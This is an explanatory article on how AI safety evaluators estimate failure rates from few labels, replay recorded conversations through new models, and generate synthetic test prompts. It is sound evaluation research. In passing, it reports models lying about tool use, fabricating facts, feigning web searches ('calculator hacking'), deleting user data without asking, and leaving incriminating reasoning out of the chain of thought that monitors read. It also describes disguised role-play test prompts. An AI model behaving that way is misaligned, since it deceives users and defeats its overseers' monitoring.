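# Extending safety evaluation with unlabelled and synthetic inputs

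## What a small set of labelled safety tests leaves unknown

A safety evaluation tests whether, and how often, an AI model responds in ways that could do harm. The evaluator runs the model on a set of inputs, such as questions that a user might ask, and judges the responses. Reliable judgement takes a person's time, often an expert's, so evaluators usually have few judged cases. Meanwhile, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive billions of queries a day. Evaluators therefore add inputs that nobody has judged, some from recorded use and some that a program wrote for the test, and use the judged cases to draw conclusions about the rest.

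Statisticians treat having many inputs but few labels as a missing-data problem. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, give the example of a social media company that has the text of billions of comments a day but needs slow and expensive manual work to reach a definitive verdict on any one of them. In safety evaluation, failures are also often rare, so a few hundred verdicts may include only a handful of failures.

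### Terms and an invented example

An input is the whole conversation the model receives before it replies, up to and including the user's latest message. A label is a trusted human verdict on whether the model's response to an input was safe. Labels judge the response because the same input can lead one model to respond unsafely and another to respond safely. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared seven models and found only 18 prompts on which all seven failed. On 43 other prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family failed and the other four models did not.

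An unlabelled input is a real or generated input for which there is no trusted verdict on the model's response, so a labelled conversation becomes unlabelled again when a new model answers it. A synthetic input is a test input that a program or a model wrote, rather than one from real use. A judge is a model that automatically gives verdicts on responses, and it makes errors.

A region is a set of inputs that share features such as topic, language or type of task. Coverage is the share of the regions of interest that a test set reaches, so measuring it requires first defining how to divide inputs into regions. Older coverage measures for neural networks recorded which individual neurons a test set activated, while *RACC* (2026) counts safety-related concepts in the model's internal representations. A test set can score high on one of these measures and low on the other.

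The failure rate is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the model responds unsafely. The target distribution is the one the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

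In this invented example, an assistant answers questions about medicines, and its developer holds 100,000 unlabelled conversations. The developer draws 400 of them at random and has pharmacists label the responses. The pharmacists find 24 unsafe responses, or 6%. The developer is especially interested in questions about doses for children (region A) and medicines in pregnancy (region B), each of which makes up 1% of traffic.

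| | Conversations | Labels | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 400 | 24 |
| Region A | 1,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Region B | 1,000 | 4 | 0 |

The developer also runs a judge. On the 400 labelled cases, the judge flags 20 of the 24 unsafe responses and 16 of the 376 safe ones, for a total of 36, or 9%. It flags 8% of the whole pool. Because the judge misses some unsafe responses and flags some safe ones, neither figure is the failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats such verdicts as stand-ins for labels and shows how a labelled sample can correct their bias.

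A failure rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested chatbots with users who said they intended to treat themselves. An automated judge found 26.4% of first responses unsafe, but 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations contained at least one unsafe response in their three turns. In the invented example, each conversation counts once, based on the verdict on a single reply.

### Too few inputs, too few verdicts, too few failures

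An evaluator who reports having too little data may have any of three problems, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

A region may have hardly any inputs. If the assistant has had five conversations in Yoruba, the pharmacists can label all five and still know very little, so the evaluator has to find or generate more. Public test sets have similar gaps. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that 78.5% were in English only and very few consisted of natural conversations between users and models. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, has 14 test prompts per language across four categories of harm, or three to four prompts for each combination of language and category.

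In region B, the pool holds a thousand conversations, but 996 of them have no label. Generating more questions about pregnancy would only give the pharmacists more to label. It would help more to choose better cases to label, or to use a judge whose errors the evaluator understands.

A small test set may also contain too few failures to measure their rate precisely. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found 13 failures in 360 safety cases, a rate of 3.61% with a 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. That overall estimate is usable, but the 90 cases from Claude, Anthropic's model, included only 3 failures, with an interval from 0.69% to 9.43%. When the study compared two ways of running the models, even the difference between 6 failures in 72 cases and 1 in 72 was not statistically significant. Random labelling is a poor way to study much rarer failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000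 conversations, 400 random labels have a 96% chance of missing it entirely, and the whole pool of 100,000 would contain only about ten instances.

In work at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues make a related distinction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They write that if the evaluator samples evenly from real traffic, coverage depends largely on simulating enough cases and on having an audit sensitive enough to notice the misbehaviour in them. Simulating more cases does not make the audit more sensitive.

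### How often the model fails, and whether it can fail at all

The 6% in the example is an average over a stated distribution, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 9%. It implies about 6,000 unsafe responses in the pool of 100,000. A developer needs this kind of number to decide whether to release the assistant, or whether a new version is better than the old one.

A regulator might instead ask whether any question would lead the assistant to reply with a lethal dose. An average cannot settle that. One reproducible failure would show that such a question exists, however unusual it is, but even a long run of safe responses cannot quite rule one out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's research lab, argues that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the model can produce it under some procedure. When the harm is rare,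 however, a model that can produce such an output is almost as likely to show none in testing as a model that cannot, so the absence of one is little evidence either way.

Evaluators have often collected test inputs to find out whether a model fails at all. Williams and colleagues describe the usual suites as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts, with the real ones chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such a set is good for finding failures, but a model's failure rate on it may be far from its failure rate in ordinary use.

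A language model draws its responses partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training, and used an automated judge to identify harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. "This input is safe" therefore has to mean that the chance of an unsafe response is below some level, and a single safe response is little evidence that it is.

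The result of a safety test can also depend on its wording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) wrote each test in five forms with the same meaning. On average, one form revealed 53% of the unsafe behaviour that all five revealed together, ranging from 37% to 68% across models. These figures apply only to those five forms, which are not a sample of all possible wordings. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a model labelled safe on one wording of a question would be safe on others.

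### The arithmetic of a clean result

Region B has four labels and no failures. Suppose its true failure rate is $p$ and the labels are independent random draws from it. The chance that $n$ labels all come out safe is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% one-sided confidence is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 4$, the limit is 53%. If a region failed more often than that, four tests in a row would come back safe less than one time in twenty. Any lower failure rate is compatible with the data, so region B could fail for none of its users or for as many as half of them.

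Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the formula for small trials of new therapies and warned against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a handful of patients came to no harm. For samples above about 30, $3/n$ is a close approximation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this "rule of three" and also asks how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. That question applies equally to chatbots, because a labeller who overlooks failures will also report none.

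These eight labels do not establish that the assistant handles questions about children's doses worse than questions about pregnancy. Region A had two failures in four and the other region had none, but the exact 95% interval for Region A's failure rate runs from about 7% to 93%. If both regions had the same failure rate, the two failures would still land in the same region 43% of the time. The labels are still a good reason to look harder at children's doses.

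Showing that a region's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 labels, all of them safe. Kaur calculates the same number, and about 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. These are minimums. A region with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would have no failures in 299 labels only 22% of the time. After one failure, the evaluator needs 473 labels in total to support the same claim.

If the developer divides the traffic into 100 regions of 1% each, it needs at least 299 labels per region, or 29,900 in total, about 75 times what it has. Assuming five minutes per label, which is not generous for a careful pharmacist, the labelling would take about 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. Even then, if every region had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about five of the hundred would show no failures by chance. Dividing each region again by ten languages raises the minimum to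 299,000 labels. The pool holds only 100,000 conversations, an average of 100 for each of the thousand regions, so the developer would also be short of inputs.

These calculations assume independent cases, but test sets often break that assumption because their writers produce many variants of one template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the nominal count by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 labels give roughly as much information as 157 independent ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that what counts as an independent unit depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about new templates has to hold out whole templates. More items from the old templates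 mostly add precision to a narrower claim about those templates.

### What has to be true for unlabelled inputs to help

All of these bounds apply only to the distribution the labelled cases came from. Kaur describes the extreme case, in which every failure lies in a region that the test almost never samples and users almost always visit. The test will then very likely find no failures, even though the failure rate in use is close to 100%. To draw conclusions about unlabelled cases from labelled ones, the evaluator has to assume some link between them, and researchers have proposed several.

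The simplest condition is random sampling from one distribution. The evaluator chooses which cases to label at random, so labelled and unlabelled cases differ only by chance. The invented example meets this condition by construction, which is why 6% is a fair estimate for the whole pool. It would not be a fair estimate if the developer had labelled only conversations that users complained about. The rates among labelled cases, unlabelled cases and all cases would then be three different quantities, as Zou and colleagues point out for the social media company, and the evaluator would have to say which one they want to estimate.

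Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of failure given the observed features stays the same. Suppose the labels were collected in summer and the evaluator wants to assess safety in winter, when more people ask about cold remedies. If a question about cold remedies is as likely to lead to a failure in January as in July, the summer labels remain useful once the evaluator adjusts for the new mix. Whether the chance of failure stays the same depends heavily on which features the evaluator has recorded. If more parents ask on behalf of small children in winter, and the evaluator has recorded the medicine but not the patient's age, the chance of failure given the recorded features will change.

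Under label shift, unlike covariate shift, the share of failures changes while the distribution of features among failures, and among safe cases, stays the same. The judge's flag is one such feature. If failures became twice as common next month and the judge still flagged 20 in 24 of the unsafe responses and 16 in 376 of the safe ones, label shift would hold for that flag. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) describes both assumptions and notes that transfer from labelled to unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption. Unless the features fully determine the verdict, both assumptions can hold for the same features only when nothing has shifted.

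Overlap requires that every kind of input in the target distribution had some chance of being labelled. If none of the pharmacists reads Yoruba, and so never receives conversations in it, reweighting the English labels can't fill the gap. Overlap is a weak condition. Region B meets it, because each of its conversations had a 0.4% chance of selection, but the region still yielded only four labels, with a limit of 53%.

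An evaluator can ensure random sampling and overlap by design, at least within a pool of recorded conversations. Covariate shift and label shift are assumptions about verdicts that nobody has given, so the unlabelled inputs alone cannot confirm them. Someone who picks inputs to make the model fail can deliberately violate either assumption.

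## Replaying recorded conversations through a new model

When the developer of the medicines assistant replaces the model behind it, the pharmacists' 400 labels no longer apply, but the 100,000 recorded questions remain useful. They came from real users, who will probably ask similar questions in about the same proportions, and the developer can put all of them to the new model before release. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They tried it on successive models in the GPT-5 series, which OpenAI offers through ChatGPT, and compared its forecasts with how often each model misbehaved after release.

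### How the replay works

Suppose a parent asked the old model about a child's fever and, after its answer, asked how much paracetamol to give. To replay the second question, the evaluator keeps the conversation up to and including that question, deletes everything after it, and has the candidate model (the one awaiting release) write the next reply. Williams and colleagues call the kept part the prefix. They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic and end one prefix at each, so their rates are shares of replies, not of conversations.

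The candidate replies in a setting that resembles the live product. The evaluators then use an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list. They add anything important to the list, then write and freeze judge instructions for each category. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast. After release, they run the same judge on real traffic. They check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

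For a candidate X and an older model Y, let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate at which X misbehaves when it answers prefixes from Y's traffic, and let $r(X)$ be its rate in actual use. The method uses the first to estimate the second:

$$r(X) \approx r(X \to Y)$$

The estimate can be wrong because the new model's users may ask different things from the old model's users, or because the simulated setting differs from the live one. A long prefix also contains the old model's replies, and the conversation might have gone differently with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

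No human writes the tests or labels the replayed conversations. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judges them, which makes the method easy to scale. But the same judge produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the check after release can miss errors that affect both. If the judge misses half of all harassment in both places, the forecast can match the outcome exactly while both are half the true rate. OpenAI had validated these judges for earlier safety reports, but the accuracy figures below measure how well the simulation predicts the judge's flags.

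### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective, but for GPT-5.4 the team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already public but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

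One baseline was Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. It consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. Across three successive releases, 13 category rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%).

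The sample is small, and only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4. The two methods disagreed on five changes, and the simulation was right about all five. Three of these concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts found no failures in any model and so predicted no change, which counted as a miss. A developer also does not know before release which categories will change by 1.5 times. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

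Predicting an actual rate is harder than predicting a direction. The team had to convert each failure rate on these difficult prompts into a rate in ordinary use. For each category it fitted

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the failure rate on Challenging Prompts and $q$ is the rate in real traffic. Only three earlier models were available to fit the two unknowns, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the line could be far off. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the difficult prompts, and the fitted line gave 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

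The simulation beat these converted estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts they registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

The other baseline needs no simulation at all. It assumes that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. The team had predicted that the simulation would do better than this, and the data did not support them (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the observed count of $K$ flagged replies in $N$:

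$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. The penalty for a given relative error is proportional to how common the behaviour is, so a few common categories largely determine the average. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
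|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the previous rate could not have shown. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Without that category, the simulation would have done better overall than the previous rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, describes the judge for fabricated facts as having lower precision, so the judge may account for some of the measured change in that category.

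Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in those cases the old rate was already a good prediction of the new one. Where a rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in only 3 of 9 categories. Where it changed by more, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11. A developer could reasonably investigate large predicted changes and give little weight to small ones.

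OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the categories range from about one to several hundred cases in 100,000, and a forecast that only separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well.

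### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. The judge found 35.2 cases per 100,000 in real traffic, about 21 times the 1.7 predicted by the simulation.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages are then the same as in real use, so apart from sampling noise, any difference in the rate must come from the simulated setting. They call this environment fidelity error. Comparing that replay with the original one, on GPT-5.2's traffic, isolates the effect of using somebody else's conversations, or prefix fidelity error. The two multiply to give the full error:

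$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

If old prefixes double the rate and the simulated setting halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is correct only by luck. An accurate forecast in one category is therefore weak evidence that both parts of the simulation are sound.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. Had it been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software, because they generated the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since changed this. Tools are another likely source of error, since a web search in a replay may return different results from the original, and calculator hacking happens through the browser.

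This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can fix a simulated setting more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the comparison covers two adjacent versions of one chat product, whose users had little reason to change their habits. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than they did between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so it is hard to say how much of the variation came from users. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

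To assess GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through both GPT-5.5 and the strongest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, and reported the relative change in rates. If the simulated setting inflates both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the comparison. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large in at most one comparison in ten, and it did not correct for testing many categories, so a false alarm in at least one category would not be surprising. The median environment error was 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour.

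### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody had listed

The audit is meant to find kinds of misaligned behaviour that are missing from the fixed list of categories. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. They found it when they ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so they would have caught it before the public did. They regard this as limited evidence because it is a single case and the behaviour is fairly common.

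An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misbehaviour. This result was used to derive an upper limit of about 2.9 cases per 100,000 replies for any new misbehaviour. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new behaviours at once, the chance of missing any of them would stay below 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times. Detecting calculator hacking once is weak evidence for that assumption, and a subtler behaviour could appear far more than ten times without being detected.

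### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder when the model takes actions as well as writing replies. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and sends network requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. To replay such a task faithfully, the evaluator would have to restore every file and service to its earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the evaluator is trying to predict.

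Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools by writing what each of the candidate's commands would have returned. They tested this simulator on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees, for which they had the complete state of the code. The simulator could consult the original conversation and, if the candidate repeated a command from it, return the original result. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time, look up past commands and their results, and read from network services without changing them.

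To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to chance. A weak judge would also have produced a figure near 50%, although the researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge in turn. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a newer model as the judge, the figure was 42%.

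There is less evidence that replayed conversations give the right failure rates than that they pass as real. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's coding traffic through GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. OpenAI later forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, it saw increases of about the size it had forecast.

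OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the judge relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and the system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be because the judge had less evidence. Astra also caused far fewer unintended outcomes in OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, so a good part of the improvement is probably real.

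### What outside evaluators can do with public conversations

Regulators and academics have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the resulting rates with those in real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

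In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions from WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the prediction is 20 cases per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220. That is precise enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but too imprecise for most decisions about a single rate. WildChat elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the models its users had talked to were years older.

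WildChat's conversations are short. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Predictions were much worse for six categories connected with longer tasks and tools, such as claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll give errors about 37 times larger for these categories, but an overall error of 3.6 times for misaligned behaviour. The six categories make up most of that group, so the two figures cannot be the same kind of average. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although its direction is clear.

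Outside evaluators usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. In the five-model test, hiding it from the judge raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most, about threefold, for concealed uncertainty, which is easier to detect when the judge can see in the chain of thought that the model was uncertain.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations aimed at severe misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This may be because behaviour in ordinary conversations reflects a model's general safety,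 including in severe cases. Everyday failures, such as overconfidence, may instead account for much of Petri's overall score, and Sheahan and Carroll do not claim to know which explanation is right. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

An outside evaluator can run a replay, but only the developer can check how accurate it was. The published checks cover only OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI's models. The errors could be larger for another company's models.

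### Later tests and remaining gaps

As of October 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published a replication. OpenAI has kept using the method. It forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour from GPT-5.4's traffic, but wrote in the GPT-5.6 report that it had since changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what happened. When that report came out, GPT-5.4 was still the only release for which OpenAI had published both a blind forecast and the outcome.

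The closest outside work, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), tests a different kind of simulation, in which synthetic customers, played by a model, replace recorded ones and react to what the agent says. The study looked at customer service agents at the Brazilian bank Nubank. It compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of one agent, and the versions' automated scores in simulation correlated strongly with their scores in real conversations. Four versions are few for a correlation, the scores mostly measure quality of service, and some of the study's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. The study still supports the broader idea that simulations can guide release decisions. When Nubank used simulations to choose a new model and then tried it on real customers, the share who resolved their problem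 without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points.

OpenAI's samples also leave out a lot of traffic. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, access through other companies' software, temporary chats, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and every conversation with an attached file. For example, it would not include a conversation in which a parent photographs a medicine bottle and asks about the dose. The excluded conversations had no chance of selection, so they fail the overlap condition from the previous section, and a larger sample of the remaining traffic would not help.

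New features cause a similar problem. If the next version of the medicines assistant can order prescriptions, no old conversation contains a request to order one. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method still works when a model's abilities change suddenly. Old conversations are an even poorer guide to deliberate attacks on the new feature. Replay also misses rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

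Replay also reproduces the gaps in the recorded traffic. Generating a hundred replies to each of the assistant's five Yoruba conversations would show how much the model's answers vary on those questions, but would show almost nothing about what other Yoruba speakers might ask.

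## Generating test inputs for regions with few cases

The developer of the medicines assistant could write more Yoruba questions by hand, but this is slow. Evaluators often ask a language model to write test questions instead, which costs little. In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 28,660 test questions for $70.52. The harder parts are deciding which questions to generate and knowing what a safe answer to each would be.

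### From features to verdicts

The evaluator first divides the inputs by features. For the medicines assistant, these might be the medicine, the patient's age, the language and how the question is written. One value for each feature defines a cell, such as misspelt questions in Yoruba about ibuprofen for an infant. The evaluator picks cells, and a model called the generator writes one or more questions for each. A program removes duplicates and questions that do not fit their cell. The model under test answers the rest, and a judge or a fixed rule gives a verdict on each answer.

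Some cells combine features that make no sense together. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, tested a BMW in-car assistant that recommends places to visit, and their program dropped the type of food from any request for a car repair shop. To find duplicates, they converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded requests with very similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.8). This can discard too much, because two questions about paracetamol, one for a child of 12 kg and one for a child of 21 kg, would probably count as duplicates even though the safe doses differ.

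Generators also produce invalid inputs. Two experts reviewed 50 of the navigation requests and on average judged 93.5% of them valid, but they did not review the harmful questions in the same study's safety tests. If a question meant for the infant cell never mentions the patient's age, the cell looks tested when it is not. An invalid question can also produce a false failure, for example when it asks for a restaurant that does not exist. Sorokin and colleagues therefore excluded inappropriate responses to requests that matched no place in the database.

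### What counts as a safe answer

Generated questions have no labelled answers, so a test needs another way to judge the response. Sometimes the criteria come from the request. A program that asks for an Italian restaurant with at least four stars can check the cuisine and rating of the one the assistant recommends. A similar rule could test the medicines assistant on some questions. If the developer's policy limits a single dose of paracetamol to 15 mg per kilogram, the limit for a child of 12 kg is 180 mg, and a program can check whether the dose in the answer exceeds that.

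Most safety questions have no numerical answer, so evaluators give a judge a written standard, and the results depend heavily on which standard they choose. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted a reply to a medical question as a failure if it answered directly, with no warning and no statement of the system's role. Because this rule doesn't check accuracy, a reply recommending a dangerous dose passes if it includes a disclaimer, while a correct reply without one fails.

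*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) told its judge to count a refusal as safe. That is reasonable for its test inputs, which are all meant to be harmful requests. It would be a bad rule for the medicines assistant, because a parent whose child has swallowed too many tablets needs an answer.

Judges also misapply their standards. Human reviewers in the NodeSyn study checked 700 of the automated verdicts and found 60 errors. A later section explains how to correct for such errors.

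### Filling a grid of features

ASTRAL takes the most direct approach, generating test prompts for every combination of 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (such as slang or role play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). The full set has three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, or 1,260 in total.

GPT-3.5 generated the test inputs. For each category, it could look up 20 prompts that had already led it to respond unsafely, and it also received examples of each style and technique. In one version, it could also search the web for recent news. Ugarte and colleagues added the search because fixed test sets go out of date. For example, only one of 839 entries about drugs in one public dataset mentioned fentanyl.

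ASTRAL compares its results with those from 1,260 prompts drawn at random from an existing dataset, BeaverTails, with equal numbers from each category. The models are old now, but the comparison is still informative. For GPT-4, the judge found 59 unsafe responses to prompts from the version with web search and 26 to the BeaverTails prompts. For Vicuna, an open model, it found 315 and 240. Across all seven models, ASTRAL found nearly twice as many failures as the BeaverTails prompts did. Web search helped most with Llama 2, one of the oldest models tested, raising the number of failures from 21 to 54.

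This comparison does not show that filling the grid caused the improvement. ASTRAL's generator worked from prompts that had already made a model fail, while the baseline was a random sample. Those prompts alone could account for much of the difference.

A grid guarantees that every cell gets some tests, which is useful for a neglected region. But the number of cells grows quickly as features are added. Eight features with five values each make 390,625 combinations, and testing each combination once would take more than 22 days at five seconds per test.

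### Searching near earlier failures

STELLAR tests only some combinations of features and uses the results to choose the next ones. It starts with 20 random combinations. The generator turns each into a question, the model answers, and a judge scores the answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). STELLAR then favours the combinations with the lowest scores, swaps features between them and changes a few values at random. It repeats this for two hours, after which a second judging step determines which answers count as failures.

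In safety tests of six models, STELLAR's test inputs exposed failures on average 2.2 times as often as those of the best alternative method. STELLAR also did well on BMW's navigation assistant, where Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failures from all methods into nine types. An engineer with seven years' experience of testing such systems said that all nine were realistic and that two had never come up in earlier tests. In one of these two, small wording errors in a request led the assistant to misread part of it as a place name.

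The drawback is that the search tends to stay where it first finds unsafe answers. If the first few Yoruba questions get safe answers, the program will concentrate on other combinations and leave the region almost untested.

A follow-up from the same team, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), describes STELLAR-D, which is meant to correct this. STELLAR-D keeps an archive of the failures it has found. A new question scores well if it leads to a bad answer and also if its embedding is far from the nearest question in the archive. In each round, the program also replaces some of its least promising questions with new ones drawn at random. A variant called STELLAR-DS instead generates several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

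### Deriving tests from policies and taxonomies

Grids and searches both need someone to list the features first. Lu and colleagues instead derived tests from written rules, using 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. Their system, POLARIS, splits each policy into single prohibitions, so that a ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two rules. A language model then translates each rule into logic:

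$$\forall x, y, \ldots : P(x, y, \ldots) \Rightarrow \text{Violation}(R_i)$$

Here $P$ describes who does what to what, and $R_i$ is the rule this would break. The system joins the people, objects and actions from all the rules into one network, and a language model adds plausible links between them. A random walk through the network produces an outline, such as a user who acts as a screenwriter and researches a cyberattack. The generator then turns the outline into a question, usually with a harmless-looking setting and a disguised purpose.

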